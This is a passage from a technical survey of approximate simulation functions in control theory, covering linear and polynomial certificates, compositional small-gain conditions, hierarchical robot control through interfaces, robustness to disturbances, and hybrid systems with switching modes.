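The same condition appears in work on reducing nonlinear models. *Approximate Reduction of Dynamical Systems* (Tabuada, Ames and colleagues, 2007) gives conditions for projecting a system onto a lower-dimensional space with hard bounds on the error. These conditions use notions related to incremental stability, the property that any two runs under the same input converge.

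There are two ways to get a bound when the error does not contract by itself. One is to put the disturbance back into the simple model. At k = 0, the model dz/dt = u + v, with v between −0.2 and 0.2, simulates the full model exactly but no longer predicts a single outcome. The other is to use a feedback rule, called an interface, to steer the full model back toward the simple one.

### Computing V for linear systems

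For linear systems, a computer can find V. We put the states of both models into one vector x. Without disturbances it obeys dx/dt = Fx for some matrix F, and the difference of the outputs is Hx for some matrix H. In their 2005 paper, Girard and Pappas look for a function V(x) = √(xᵀMx), where M is a symmetric matrix. Writing P ≥ Q when xᵀPx ≥ xᵀQx for every x, the two conditions become

- M ≥ HᵀH, because xᵀHᵀHx is the squared output difference, and
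- FᵀM + MF ≤ 0, because xᵀ(FᵀM + MF)x is the rate of change of xᵀMx.

These are linear matrix inequalities, in which the unknown M appears only linearly. Semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, solves them efficiently.

The two-variable model from the discussion of exact matching has dx₁/dt = −x₁ + c·x₂ and dx₂/dt = −2x₂, with output x₁. The simple model is dz/dt = −z, so the error e = x₁ − z obeys de/dt = −e + c·x₂. We try V = √(e² + m·x₂²), where the second term accounts for the error that x₂ can still cause. Half the rate of change of V² is −e² + c·e·x₂ − 2m·x₂², which is never positive if m is at least c²/8.

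If m = c²/8, the initial outputs are equal and x₂ starts at 1, then V is c/√8, or about 0.35c. For c = 0.001, this certifies a tolerance of 0.00035, about 40 percent more than the largest error that occurs.

A suitable M always exists if both models are stable, meaning that every run without inputs decays to zero. If M = HᵀH + N, the first condition only requires N ≥ 0, and the second becomes FᵀN + NF ≤ −(FᵀHᵀH + HᵀHF). Let Q ≥ 0 be a matrix at least as large as the one in brackets. Since F is stable, Lyapunov's theory guarantees that FᵀN + NF = −Q has a solution N ≥ 0, which meets both conditions. So any two stable linear models without inputs, with the same kind of output and bounded sets of initial states, are approximately bisimilar with some finite precision ε. This holds even for unrelated models, so only the size of ε is informative.

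With a disturbance, V needs a positive lower bound, like the 0.2 in the scalar case. A purely quadratic V is zero when both states are zero, so two models that start there would have to produce equal outputs forever. Girard and Pappas therefore use V(x) = max(α, √(xᵀMx)). The square root accounts for the transient error and α for the error that persists.

They strengthen the second inequality to FᵀM + MF + 2λM ≤ 0 for some positive λ, so that without disturbances √(xᵀMx) shrinks at least at the rate λ. The floor α must then be at least 1/λ times the strongest push that one model's inputs can exert when the other model's inputs are chosen to offset it as well as possible. In the scalar case, λ is k and the push is 0.2, so the smallest allowed floor is 0.2/k. Such a V exists for any two stable linear models with bounded inputs. Girard and colleagues mention a Matlab toolbox, MATISSE, that computes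 it.

Unstable systems generally have no V that is finite for all pairs of states, because runs that start slightly apart can separate without limit. Girard and Pappas split each model into a part that decays and a part that does not. They require the non-decaying parts to match exactly, set V to infinity when they do not, and allow a tolerance only in the decaying parts. The order in which the inputs are chosen then matters even in the inequality for the rate of change, because the second model's input has to keep the non-decaying parts matched, and which inputs do so depends on the first model's input.

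### Polynomial systems

If the equations and outputs are polynomials, one can look for V as the square root of a polynomial q. Two other polynomials must then be nonnegative everywhere: q minus the squared output difference, and the negative of q's rate of change. Checking whether a polynomial is nonnegative is hard in general, so one instead requires both to be sums of squares of polynomials, which guarantees that they are nonnegative. Finding coefficients that meet this requirement is again a semidefinite program, for which Girard and colleagues use the Matlab toolbox SOSTOOLS.

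Take dx/dt = −x³ and dz/dt = −z³ with q = (x − z)². The rate of change of q with its sign reversed is 2(x − z)(x³ − z³), which equals

2(x − z)² · [(x + z/2)² + ¾z²].

This expands to a sum of two squares, so V = |x − z| is a simulation function, and the distance between any two runs of this system never increases.

Nonlinear contraction can be weak when the error is small. If a disturbance of at most 0.2 acts on x, the same algebra shows that |x − z| falls whenever it exceeds the cube root of 0.8, about 0.93. Reducing the disturbance tenfold lowers this bound only to 0.43, because the contraction weakens as the cube of the error.

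These programs grow quickly with the number of variables. Comparing two models with ten variables each involves 20 variables, and for a polynomial of degree four, the unknown matrix then has 231 rows. With 200 variables in total, it has 20,301 rows. Linear systems avoid this growth because a quadratic V is enough for them.

The same technique can compute the simulation function V together with a controller. *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Smith, Yin and Arcak, 2019) does this for the low-level controller that makes the full system follow its simpler model.

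A simple model an engineer wants to use may not satisfy the usual conditions for a simulation function. Smith, Arcak and Zamani (2020), in *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation*, note that earlier methods sometimes work only if the simple model has as many variables as the full one, and so simplifies nothing. They introduce practical simulation functions, which may grow at a rate limited by an extra term Δ(z) that depends on the simple model's state. The long-run error is then bounded as long as Δ(z) is, so a controller for the simple model also has to keep Δ(z) small.

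In one example, the full model has two variables, with dx₁/dt = −1.5x₁³ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + u, and its output is their average. A single variable with dz/dt = −1.5z³ + u replaces both. The simulation function is V = ½(x₁ − z)² + ½(x₂ − z)², which is at least the squared output error. Its rate of change is at most −V²/8 + 3z⁴/8. If |z| never exceeds 1, V eventually settles to at most √3, so the output error settles to at most 1.32. That is a poor guarantee for a quantity that stays between −1 and 1. Under a constant input, the outputs settle only about 7 percent apart. The method applies to this system, but an engineer would need a V that gives a tighter bound before relying on it.

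### Networks of parts

A large system often consists of parts that affect one another, and finding a simulation function V for each part is much easier than finding one for the whole. If the parts only run in parallel and share labels, the sum of their simulation functions is a simulation function for the composition. Girard and Pappas prove this for the case where the distance between the composition's outputs is the sum of the distances between the parts' outputs. Feedback is more difficult because an error in one part changes the signal it sends to another, whose error then changes the signal that comes back.

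Rungger and Zamani (2015), in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, give a condition under which these errors stay under control. Their simulation functions compare a full model that we can steer with a simple one. In the linear case, the function Vᵢ of part i satisfies

dVᵢ/dt ≤ −λᵢVᵢ + ρᵢ·|input of the simple model| + μᵢ·|difference in the signals from other parts|.

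The first term makes old errors fade. The second arises because the full model may not be able to copy every movement of the simple one. The third passes on errors from neighbouring parts.

When two parts send each other their outputs and V₂ stays constant, its effect on V₁ settles at no more than g₁V₂, where g₁ = μ₁/λ₁ is the gain of the first part. With g₂ defined in the same way, each trip around the loop multiplies an error by g₁g₂. The small-gain condition requires this product to be below 1. If each part also adds an error of 0.1 of its own and both gains are 0.5, each error settles at no more than 0.2, because 0.2 = 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.1. With both gains at 0.95, the bound is 2, and with both at 1.1, the method gives no bound. The product of the gains plays the same role here as L does for errors that build up from step to step.

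For networks of any size, Rungger and Zamani collect the gains in a matrix and require all its eigenvalues to have absolute value below 1. An eigenvector of this matrix gives a weight for each part, and the largest weighted Vᵢ is a simulation function for the whole network. A network without feedback loops always meets the condition, because an error in one part cannot return to that part.

The example network has four parts and ten variables. Two parts are each a chain of three integrators, and the other two, with two variables each, lie on parallel paths between them. The simplified network has four variables, one for each part. When every coupling strength is 0.5, the published coefficients imply that an error shrinks to about 11 percent of its size each time it goes around the loop. The couplings could be about twice as strong before the condition failed.

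### Two examples of verification

Girard and Pappas end their 2007 article with two safety problems. In the first, a linear system has a bounded disturbance and a polytope of initial states, and a simpler linear system with its own disturbance approximates it. They construct V by hand, verify condition 1 with the triangle inequality, and show that for any disturbance in either system, the other has a disturbance that keeps V from growing. The initial states then give a precision of 1. The simpler system's reachable outputs are easy to compute, and expanding this set by 1 in every direction gives a region that the full system's outputs can never leave.

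The second example is the system with 100 variables, which was proved safe using the simple model with ten variables but not the one with six. Both models had to keep the six growing directions, since an error in any of these would grow without limit. For each model, Girard and Pappas solved a Lyapunov equation to obtain a quadratic V, then computed ε from the initial states. This example has no disturbance, so the tolerance comes entirely from the transient phase.

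V depends on the states of both models, so with the six-variable model it is a function of 106 variables. The method still saves time, because finding V requires only matrix algebra on the full model, and the slow calculation of reachable outputs uses only the six-variable model.

An experiment in Girard and Pappas's 2005 paper includes disturbances. The full system has ten variables, ten inputs and two outputs, and four of its directions are unstable. A model with just these four directions was too coarse to prove safety. Adding the two stable directions that decay most slowly gave a six-variable model that was accurate enough for the proof. Slow directions are a sensible choice because, as in the scalar case, a persistent disturbance causes an error proportional to 1/k in a direction that decays at rate k.

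In both experiments, someone had to guess how many variables to keep and guess again when the proof failed. The method gives no way to tell in advance which simple model will be good enough.

### When the search finds no V

For regular systems, the branching distance is a simulation function. So if B simulates A with some finite precision, there is a simulation function V that gives a finite value for the initial states. A search may still fail to find one, because it covers only functions of a particular form. In the two-variable example, a search among multiples of |x₁ − z| fails for any nonzero c, but adding a term for x₂ solves the problem. Sum-of-squares methods can also miss a valid V because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Similarly, the small-gain condition can fail just because the simulation functions for the subsystems are too crude.

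Proving that two models diverge requires a run of one model that the other cannot match. In the scalar case with k = 0, holding w at 0.2 produces such a run, because the error is then 0.2t.

For linear systems, Rungger and Zamani give necessary and sufficient conditions for a simulation function, as they define it, to exist. There must be a linear subspace of pairs of states with equal outputs. The full model's input must be able to keep the pair inside this subspace when the simple model's input is zero and both models receive the same signals from other parts, and it must be able to bring every other pair toward the subspace. Whenever any such simulation function V exists, one of the form √(xᵀMx) does too, so there is no need to try more complicated functions.

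Even then, the models may be close. Rungger and Zamani require errors to decay when the inputs are zero, while Girard and Pappas require only that V not grow. The states of the models dx/dt = 0 and dz/dt = 0 never change, so any initial difference between them stays the same. These models therefore have no simulation function in Rungger and Zamani's sense, but |x − z| is one in Girard and Pappas's sense, and the models agree exactly if they start from the same state.

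A more common problem is a V whose ε is too large to be useful. The simple model may be too coarse, in which case adding variables helps, as it did in both experiments. V may also be a loose bound on the branching distance, in which case a better V for the same two models can give an ε small enough for the proof. If the simple model has to choose between branches too early, as in the early-choice example, both remedies may fail.

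## Carrying a controller from a simple model to the full one

A simple model can help control a system as well as prove it safe. In *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations*, Girard and Pappas (2006) proposed designing the controller on the simple model and making the full model follow it, with a guaranteed limit on how far their outputs can differ. A planner can then treat a robot as a point that can reach any velocity instantly, even though the real robot has mass and needs time to speed up and slow down.

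### Which model has to follow

For control, the full model must be able to simulate the simple one, because the controller determines what the simple model does. This is the reverse of safety proofs, where the simple model must simulate the full one.

Suppose a robot can drive at up to 1 metre per second and a simple model of it allows speeds up to 10. The model simulates the robot exactly, so it can be used in a safety proof. But a plan made on this model may require a speed of 9, and the robot would fall further and further behind. If the model is instead limited to 0.5 metres per second, the robot can keep up with every plan made on it, but the model can't be used for the proof because it leaves out some of what the robot might do.

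Simulation only guarantees that a suitable input for the full model exists, but a working controller has to compute it. It does so with a rule called the interface, which takes the simple model's current input v and state z and the full model's current state x, and returns an input u for the full model. The interface cannot use future values of v, because the controller may not have chosen them yet.

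The whole scheme has four steps:

1. Find a simulation function and an interface for the two models, and compute the precision ε.
2. Tighten the goal by ε, for example by treating every wall as ε thicker than it is.
3. Design a controller that meets the tightened goal on the simple model.
4. Run the simple model on a computer while the machine operates. The controller picks v, the computer updates z, and the interface computes u from v, z and the measured state x.

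In the last step, only the interface reacts to the real machine. The controller uses the state of the simple model, which is known exactly because the model runs on a computer. The drawback is that the simple model keeps moving even if something blocks the robot.

The simple and full models may take different kinds of input, such as a velocity and a force. This distinguishes the scheme from ordinary model reduction, where a typical aim is for both models to respond similarly to the same input. *Bridging Abstraction-Based Hierarchical Control and Moment Matching* (Niu, Shakib and Scarciotti, 2025) explains how the two approaches are related.

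### A robot with inertia

Fainekos, Girard and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Dynamic Robots*, apply the scheme to a robot that has to visit several regions in a set order. The full model has a position p and a velocity q in the plane, and its input is the acceleration:

dp/dt = q, dq/dt = u, with |u| ≤ umax.

The simple model has only a position z, and its input is the velocity:

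dz/dt = v, with |v| ≤ vmax.

The output of each model is its position. The distance |p − z| is not a simulation function, because it ignores the robot's velocity. Let e = p − z be the position error, and let w = e + 2q. The vector w is zero when the robot is heading straight for the simple robot's position at a speed of half the distance per second. For any positive number α, the simulation function is

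V = max(√E, 2·vmax), where E = |e|² + α|w|².

Fainekos and colleagues use the square of this V, which makes no difference to the result. The interface is

u = v/2 − (1 + α)/(4α)·e − q.

The second term pulls the robot toward the simple one like a spring, and the third slows it like friction. With this input, the errors obey

de/dt = (w − e)/2 − v and dw/dt = −w/2 − e/(2α).

The rate of change of E is 2e·de/dt + 2αw·dw/dt. When we insert the two equations, the terms containing e·w cancel, which is the reason for the odd coefficient (1 + α)/(4α), and what remains is

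dE/dt = −E − 2e·v.

Since |e| is at most √E and |v| is at most vmax, this rate is at most √E·(2·vmax − √E). The rate is never positive when √E is at least 2·vmax, so V never grows. If the robot starts at rest at the simple robot's position, then E starts at zero, and the two positions never differ by more than 2·vmax.

This works only if the robot can produce the acceleration that the interface asks for. Substituting q = (w − e)/2 into the interface gives u = v/2 + (α − 1)/(4α)·e − w/2. As long as √E is at most 2·vmax, |e| is at most 2·vmax and |w| is at most 2·vmax/√α. The robot can therefore always comply if

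(vmax/2)·(1 + |1 − 1/α| + 2/√α) ≤ umax.

For α = 100 and a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, the precision is 0.4 metres, and the robot must be able to accelerate at 0.1·(1 + 0.99 + 0.2) = 0.219 metres per second squared or more.

A larger α reduces the acceleration needed without affecting the precision, but it restricts the starting state more. If the robot is already moving when the simple model starts from its position, the guarantee of 0.4 metres holds only for starting speeds up to vmax/√α.

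| α | Acceleration needed | Highest starting speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.275 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.219 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.202 | 0.002 |

### How much better could an interface be?

For this interface, 0.4 metres is close to the true worst case. If the simple robot drives straight ahead at 0.2 metres per second, the real one settles 0.396 metres behind it.

A faster interface reduces the lag but needs a stronger motor. Rescaling time in the formulas shows that an interface that reacts twice as fast has a precision of 0.2 metres and needs an acceleration of 0.438 metres per second squared. Lowering the top speed to 0.1 metres per second gives the original interface the same precision with half its original acceleration, but the task takes longer.

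Because the real robot has inertia, no interface can guarantee an ε smaller than vmax²/umax. Suppose the simple robot drives in one direction at top speed for a long time. To stay within ε of it, the real robot must at some point move at least about as fast, and it is then at most ε behind. If the simple robot reverses at that moment, the real one moves at 2·vmax relative to it and takes a time 2·vmax/umax to match the new velocity. During that time it gains 2·vmax²/umax on the simple robot. It started at most ε behind and may end at most ε ahead, so 2ε must be at least 2·vmax²/umax.

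For a top speed of 0.2 and an acceleration of 0.219, this limit is 0.18 metres. The interface of Fainekos and colleagues is therefore within a factor of 2.2 of the best possible. Some lag is useful because a robot that trails behind has room to turn around.

### The linear theorem

The robot is a special case of a theorem for linear systems from Girard and Pappas (2009), in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*. Let the full model be dx/dt = A₁x + B₁u with output C₁x, and let the simple model be dz/dt = A₂z + B₂v with output C₂z. The theorem needs two matrices P and Q that meet the matching conditions

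- PA₂ = A₁P + B₁Q, and
- C₂ = C₁P.

The matrix P maps each state z of the simple model to a target state Pz of the full model. The second condition ensures that z and Pz have the same output. The first ensures that the input u = Qz keeps the full model exactly on its target as z changes, as long as v is zero.

The full model must also be stabilisable, which means that some feedback matrix K makes every run of dx/dt = (A₁ + B₁K)x decay to zero. With this feedback in place, some positive definite matrix M and decay rate λ satisfy the same kind of matrix inequalities as for two stable models, M ≥ C₁ᵀC₁ and (A₁ + B₁K)ᵀM + M(A₁ + B₁K) ≤ −2λM. After a change of variables, a semidefinite program can find K and M together for a given λ. The simulation function and the interface are

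V = √((x − Pz)ᵀM(x − Pz)) and u = Rv + Qz + K(x − Pz),

where R is any matrix of the right size. To see why this works, let e = x − Pz be the distance from the target. The matching conditions cancel every term that contains z, which leaves

de/dt = (A₁ + B₁K)e + (B₁R − PB₂)v.

The feedback makes old errors decay, but the simple model's input v adds new ones. V falls whenever it is larger than c·|v|, where c = ‖√M(B₁R − PB₂)‖/λ and the double bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The outputs therefore never differ by more than the initial value of V or c times the largest value of |v|, whichever is larger.

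So the tolerance grows in proportion to the simple model's input. The matrix R doesn't affect whether the method works, so we can choose it to make c as small as possible. If some R satisfies B₁R = PB₂, then c is zero, and a full model that starts on its target follows the simple one exactly.

For the robot, the matching conditions force Q to be zero and the target state to be position z with velocity zero. The interface therefore steers the robot toward standing still at the simple robot's position, even when the simple robot is moving. No R makes c zero, because the velocity v changes the target position directly, while the acceleration u changes only the robot's velocity. The best choice is R = ½, which together with λ = ½ gives c = 2 and reproduces the precision of 2·vmax.

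The theorem places no limit on the full model's input, so an engineer must check separately that the machine can deliver it. In an example from Niu and colleagues' 2025 paper, two masses of 20 and 10 kilograms hang together on springs, with a force acting on each. The simple model oscillates at 10 radians per second, while the natural frequencies of the masses on their springs are 3.2 and 1.6 radians per second. At the simulation's starting state, the term Qz alone amounts to a force of about 7,900 newtons on the heavier mass, about forty times its weight. The errors decay as the theorem predicts, but few real actuators could produce such a force.

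### Keeping the abilities of the full model

The full model can easily follow a simple model that always stands still, but such a simple model is useless for planning. Girard and Pappas therefore also require the simple model to be able to reproduce every output of the full one. Without this requirement, the search for a controller may fail on the simple model even though the full model could reach the goal.

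In the linear case, it is enough to find a matrix Π such that each full state x has the same output as the simple state Πx, and for every x and u some input v satisfies Π(A₁x + B₁u) = A₂Πx + B₂v. The simple model then simulates the full one exactly, and the full model simulates the simple one within a tolerance. For the robot, Π keeps the position and drops the velocity q, and the input is v = q.

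The 2009 paper also gives a way to build a simple model that meets both requirements. We choose a subspace of full states, spanned by the columns of P, such that some input can keep the full model inside the subspace and the states in it can produce every output. The matching conditions then determine A₂, C₂ and Q. The simple model would otherwise miss motions of the full model that leave the subspace, so it gets extra inputs to imitate them, such as the robot's velocity input. In the example with the springs, the full model has four variables and two inputs, and the simple model has two variables and four inputs.

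The two requirements conflict because reproducing every output may require a very large v, and the tolerance grows with v. In practice the engineer has to limit v, so the simple model cannot reproduce the full model's fastest motions. With vmax at 0.2, for example, the planner cannot plan motions at 1 metre per second, even though the real robot could drive that fast.

*Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (2007), an earlier paper by the same two authors, gave a procedure for building simple models and used it to control a class of linear systems with many variables.

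### Nonlinear full models

For nonlinear systems, the target state need not be a linear function of z. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026), in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems*, replace Pz by a function p(z) and Qz by a function l(z). If the full model is dx/dt = f(x, u) and the simple model moves as dz/dt = φ(z) when v is zero, the first matching condition becomes

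(∂p/∂z)·φ(z) = f(p(z), l(z)).

This is a partial differential equation for p, which is hard to solve when the full model has many variables. It is much easier to solve if the simple model's state stays constant without input, because φ is then zero and the condition only requires p(z) to be an equilibrium of the full model under the constant input l(z). The robot has this form too, since a robot at rest stays at rest when nothing accelerates it.

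The feedback must now be able to bring any run of the full model toward any other. This is weaker than incremental stability, which requires runs to converge without feedback. The guarantee may hold only in a region of states, so the controller for the simple model has to keep it inside that region.

Earlier methods covered special classes, such as nonlinear systems that a change of variables makes linear. Niu and colleagues demonstrate their method on a Ćuk converter, a circuit that converts one direct-current voltage into another. The practical simulation functions of Smith and colleagues can still be used when the matching conditions hold only approximately.

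### Wind and other disturbances

The linear theorem assumes that only the interface acts on the full model. *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances* (Kurtz, Wensing and Lin, 2020) adds a term B_d·d to the full model, where d is an unknown disturbance with a known maximum size. V and the interface stay the same, and V still falls whenever it exceeds c·|v| + c_d·|d|, with c_d = ‖√M·B_d‖/λ. The two models' outputs then differ by at most the larger of the initial V and the largest value this sum can take.

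Kurtz and colleagues use the example of a robot whose input sets the rate of change of its acceleration. It has to follow a velocity-controlled point through a narrow passage to a goal. Without disturbances, the tolerance is 0.2258, and the robot arrives safely. They then add a steady wind that pushes the robot down and to the left at 0.2 units per second in each direction. With a plan based on the old tolerance, the robot hits the walls several times. The corrected tolerance is 0.6767, and the robot reaches the goal with a plan that keeps this distance from the walls.

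Tripling the tolerance is somewhat more than necessary for this wind. With the published feedback gains, the wind eventually displaces the robot by about 0.28, but the bound allows for 0.45. That difference could determine whether a passage counts as wide enough for the robot to use.

The gap can be much larger if V was chosen without disturbances in mind. If gusts accelerate the robot of Fainekos and colleagues, which has a top speed of 0.2, by up to 0.01, the formula adds 4√α·0.01 to the tolerance. For α = 100, the tolerance doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although a steady gust displaces the robot by only 0.04. The robot now needs an acceleration of 0.338 to guarantee that it can carry out every command from the interface. For α = 1, the tolerance rises only to 0.44 and the robot needs an acceleration of 0.32. The larger α requires less acceleration for the same precision when there is no wind,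 but even this light wind makes the smaller α better in both respects.

Kurtz and colleagues also consider sudden pushes, such as the impact when a walking robot's foot hits the ground. Each push raises V by at most J, and V then falls until the next one. They conclude that if the pushes are at least 1/λ apart, the tolerance has to grow only by J. The proof assumes that V keeps falling at its initial rate, but the decay is exponential, so 37 percent of the rise remains after a time of 1/λ. With pushes a time T apart, the rises can add up to J/(1 − e^(−λT)), which is 1.58·J for T = 1/λ. In their example the pushes come every 2.5 seconds and λ is 1.1, so the correction is small, from the published tolerance of 0.678 to about 0.71.

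*Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Piecewise Affine Systems* (2022) extends the approach to systems that follow different linear equations in different regions, and uses separate interface matrices for each region.

### Relating the input as well

A robot can easily follow a fast point if the point changes velocity gradually. The guarantees above can't use this fact, because they allow v to change in any way at any moment. Covering sudden reversals requires a precision of at least vmax²/umax, even if the planner never produces such a reversal.

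Zhong, Arcak and Zamani (2024), in *Hierarchical Control for Cyber-Physical Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, introduced a more permissive relation for discrete-event systems and discrete-time linear systems. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control for Continuous-time Systems via General Approximate Alternating Simulation Relations*, extended it to continuous time. The relation consists of triples (x, z, v) instead of pairs, so whether two states are related can depend on the simple model's current input. The outputs in a related triple differ by at most ε. From every related triple, at least one continuation of v must have a matching input u that keeps the triple related, whereas the older relation requires a matching u for every continuation of v.

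The definition alone guarantees very little. For example, it holds with ε = 0 for the set of all triples in which both robots are at the same place, the real one is at rest and v is zero, because nothing moves if v and u stay zero. This set only shows that the real robot can follow a point that never moves. A planner needs to know which inputs v are allowed, and the simulation function provides this information.

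For linear systems, Huang and colleagues replace the target state Pz by Pz + Sv, where S is a new matrix with C₁S = 0, so that the added term does not affect the output. With e = x − Pz − Sv, the interface is u = Ke + Qz + Rv. If the first matching condition holds, the error obeys

de/dt = (A₁ + B₁K)e + (A₁S + B₁R − PB₂)v − S·dv/dt.

For a robot moving along a line, we can choose S so that the target has position z and velocity v instead of zero. With R = 0, the term in v then disappears, and v contributes to the error only through its rate of change. Setting S = 0 recovers the 2009 theorem. Huang and colleagues also allow the first matching condition to fail slightly, which adds an error proportional to the size of z.

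Their case study uses this robot with ε = 0.5. With the rate of change of v limited to 0.0486, V settles at no more than 0.4. The remaining 0.1 leaves room for small jumps in v. A jump moves the target at once, which raises V in proportion to the jump's size, and V must not exceed 0.5. When V is 0.4, v can jump by about 0.049, and V must fall again before the next jump.

In the first test, v jumps several times as the robot approaches its goal. The output error stays below 0.5, but this test doesn't require the new relation. The simple robot never goes faster than about 0.04, and the interface of Fainekos and colleagues with α = 1 would guarantee a tolerance of about 0.14 for a robot that starts from rest in the same position.

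In the second, more demanding test, the velocity v rises steadily to 1 over 50 seconds and then stays there. The new interface keeps the error below 0.5 with an acceleration of at most 0.569, while the error under the older method exceeds 0.5. Huang and colleagues state that no relation of the older kind with precision 0.5 exists here. The argument about sudden reversals confirms this, since with a top speed of 1 and a maximum acceleration of 0.569, the older kind cannot have a precision better than 1²/0.569, or about 1.76.

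The guarantee requires a limit on how fast v may change, so the planning problem has to include that limit. Apart from small jumps, the simple robot needs at least 20 seconds to reach a speed of 1 and more than 40 to reverse from that speed.

Much of the restriction comes from the choice of V and the interface, not from inertia. If v changes steadily at the maximum rate of 0.0486, the real robot ends up only about 0.037 from the simple one, less than a tenth of the 0.4 that V allows. An interface that also used the rate of change of v could reduce the error further. With u = dv/dt + Ke, the error equation for this robot has no input term, so a robot that starts with zero error would follow every continuous v exactly, as long as it could accelerate enough.

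A planner that has to limit the rate of change of v must also keep track of v as well as z, which makes the simple model less simple. In this example, the simple model becomes a point with a position, a velocity and a limit on its acceleration. It then has as many variables as the full model and less than a tenth of the acceleration. For the robot of Kurtz and colleagues, which has a position, a velocity and an acceleration, the simple model would still have one fewer variable in each direction of motion.

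## Systems that jump between modes

The simulation functions described so far compare two models that each follow a single set of equations. A thermostat or a gearbox switches between several sets, and two models that were close before a switch may not be close after it. One model may switch when the other cannot, or the switch may reset their states to values that are further apart.

In their 2007 paper on hybrid systems, Girard and colleagues keep the full model A and the simple model B in the same mode at all times. Each mode has its own simulation function, and four conditions ensure that the models still match after each jump.

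### The four conditions

Suppose A and B have the same modes and the same possible jumps between modes. For each mode i, let Vᵢ be a simulation function for the equations that A and B follow in that mode, and choose a positive error level βᵢ. A state a of A and a state b of B form a pair if they are in the same mode i and Vᵢ(a, b) ≤ βᵢ.

Let Inv, G and R stand for the invariants, guards and resets, and write Nᵢ(S, βᵢ) for the set of all states b of B with Vᵢ(a, b) ≤ βᵢ for at least one a in S. The conditions are:

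1. Nᵢ(Inv_A(i), βᵢ) ⊆ Inv_B(i) for every mode i. As long as A may remain in a mode, B may remain there too, from any state paired with A's.
2. Nᵢ(G_A(i, k), βᵢ) ⊆ G_B(i, k) for every jump from a mode i to a mode k. Whenever A may jump, B may make the same jump.
3. βₖ ≥ max max min Vₖ(a′, b′) for every jump from i to k. The first max runs over all pairs (a, b) in mode i with a in G_A(i, k), the second over the states a′ in R_A(a), and the min over the states b′ in R_B(b). An error within the old mode's level must lead to an error within the new mode's level.
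4. βᵢ ≥ max min Vᵢ(a, b) for every mode i, where the max runs over A's initial states in that mode and the min over B's.

B then simulates A with precision ε, where ε is the largest of the error levels. The proof starts from a pair of states in mode i. While A flows, B has an input that keeps Vᵢ from growing, and condition 1 allows B to stay in the mode. When A jumps to mode k, condition 2 allows B to jump at the same moment, and by condition 3 B can land in a state with Vₖ ≤ βₖ. The first such pair exists by condition 4. In each mode i, the outputs differ by at most βᵢ, so the bound can be tighter in some modes than in others.

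For example, let A be a room with a thermostat. With the heater on, the temperature obeys dx/dt = 30 − x, and the heater may switch off once the room reaches 21 degrees and must switch off by 22. With the heater off, dx/dt = 10 − x, and the heater may switch on once the room cools to 19 degrees and must switch on by 18. B has a slightly stronger heater, with dz/dt = 30.1 − z, and starts at the same temperature as A. The function V = max(|x − z|, 0.1) works in both modes, and switching leaves the temperature unchanged, so both error levels can be 0.1. Conditions 1 and 2 then require B to be able to switch off at any temperature between 20.9 and 22.1 degrees, and to switch on at any temperature between 17.9 and 19.1.

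These wider guards and invariants make a safety proof less precise. B's temperature can range from 17.9 to 22.1 degrees. Allowing for the tolerance of 0.1 gives a range of 17.8 to 22.2 for A, although A stays between 18 and 22. The tolerance is counted twice, once in B's switching rules and once in the comparison of outputs. If two guards that lead to different modes lie close together, widening them can also make them overlap, and B may then be able to enter a mode that A could never reach from there.

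### When suitable error levels exist

Condition 3 links the error levels to one another, because each jump passes an error on to the next mode. Girard and colleagues identify three classes of systems for which one can compute suitable levels.

In the first class, the system never returns to a mode it has left. We can then number the modes so that every jump leads to a higher number, compute β₁ from the initial states, and work through the other modes in order. Each level must cover both the mode's own initial states and the errors that arrive from earlier modes. If the sets involved are bounded, the levels are finite, but they may grow quickly. If a system passes through five modes and every reset doubles the error, an error level of 0.01 in the first mode becomes 0.16 in the fifth.

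The second class has memoryless resets, where the state after a jump does not depend on the state before it. For example, a filling machine starts each new bottle empty. Old errors disappear at every jump, so we can compute each level separately.

In the third class, resets are contracting, which means they never increase the error measured by the simulation functions. For every a′ that A can jump to, B can jump to some b′ with Vₖ(a′, b′) ≤ Vᵢ(a, b). A single level β then works for all modes, and it only has to be large enough for the initial states. This class includes the thermostat and any system whose resets change nothing and whose modes share one simulation function.

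Outside these classes, there may be no suitable levels. Suppose a system alternates between two modes, and the simulation function in each is the error itself, |x − z|. The jump from mode 1 to mode 2 leaves the error unchanged, but the jump back doubles it. Condition 3 then requires β₂ ≥ β₁ and β₁ ≥ 2β₂, so β₁ ≥ 2β₁, which no finite positive number satisfies. If the error doesn't shrink between jumps, an initial error of 0.01 exceeds 10 after ten cycles.

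If the error shrinks between jumps, the two models may stay close even though these conditions fail. Suppose the error decays as e⁻ᵗ in both modes, and the system always spends at least one unit of time in mode 1. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 2 · 0.37 = 0.74, so the error tends to zero. Condition 3 does not account for this decay because it allows the error at a jump to be as large as the level of the mode.

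A better simulation function solves the problem. We add to both models a clock c that resets to zero when the system enters mode 1, pair only states with equal clocks, and use V₁ = |x − z| · exp(min(c, 1)). During the first unit of time, the exponential factor offsets the decay of the error, so V₁ stays constant. When the system leaves mode 1, the error is therefore at most β₁/2.72. Setting β₂ = β₁/2 then satisfies condition 3 for both jumps.

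### A robot with six modes

Girard and colleagues tried the theorem on the robot with inertia from the discussion of control, with a top speed of 0.2 and α = 100. They wanted to know where the robot can go if it starts at rest somewhere on the line from (0, 4) to (0, 6). A controller on top of the interface has six modes, each with its own constant velocity v of magnitude 0.2, and changes mode at certain places in the plane.

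In each mode, the full model has six variables, two each for the robot's position, its velocity, and the position w of the moving point that the interface makes the robot follow. The simple model is a point in the plane with dz/dt = v. It has to simulate the robot because it is used to prove safety.

The simulation function is the robot's tracking function, which is never below 0.4, plus the distance |w − z|. This function is the same in all six modes and the resets change nothing, so the system belongs to the third class, with a common level of 0.4. At this level |w − z| must be zero, so the simple model copies w exactly and the whole tolerance is available for the robot's lag behind w.

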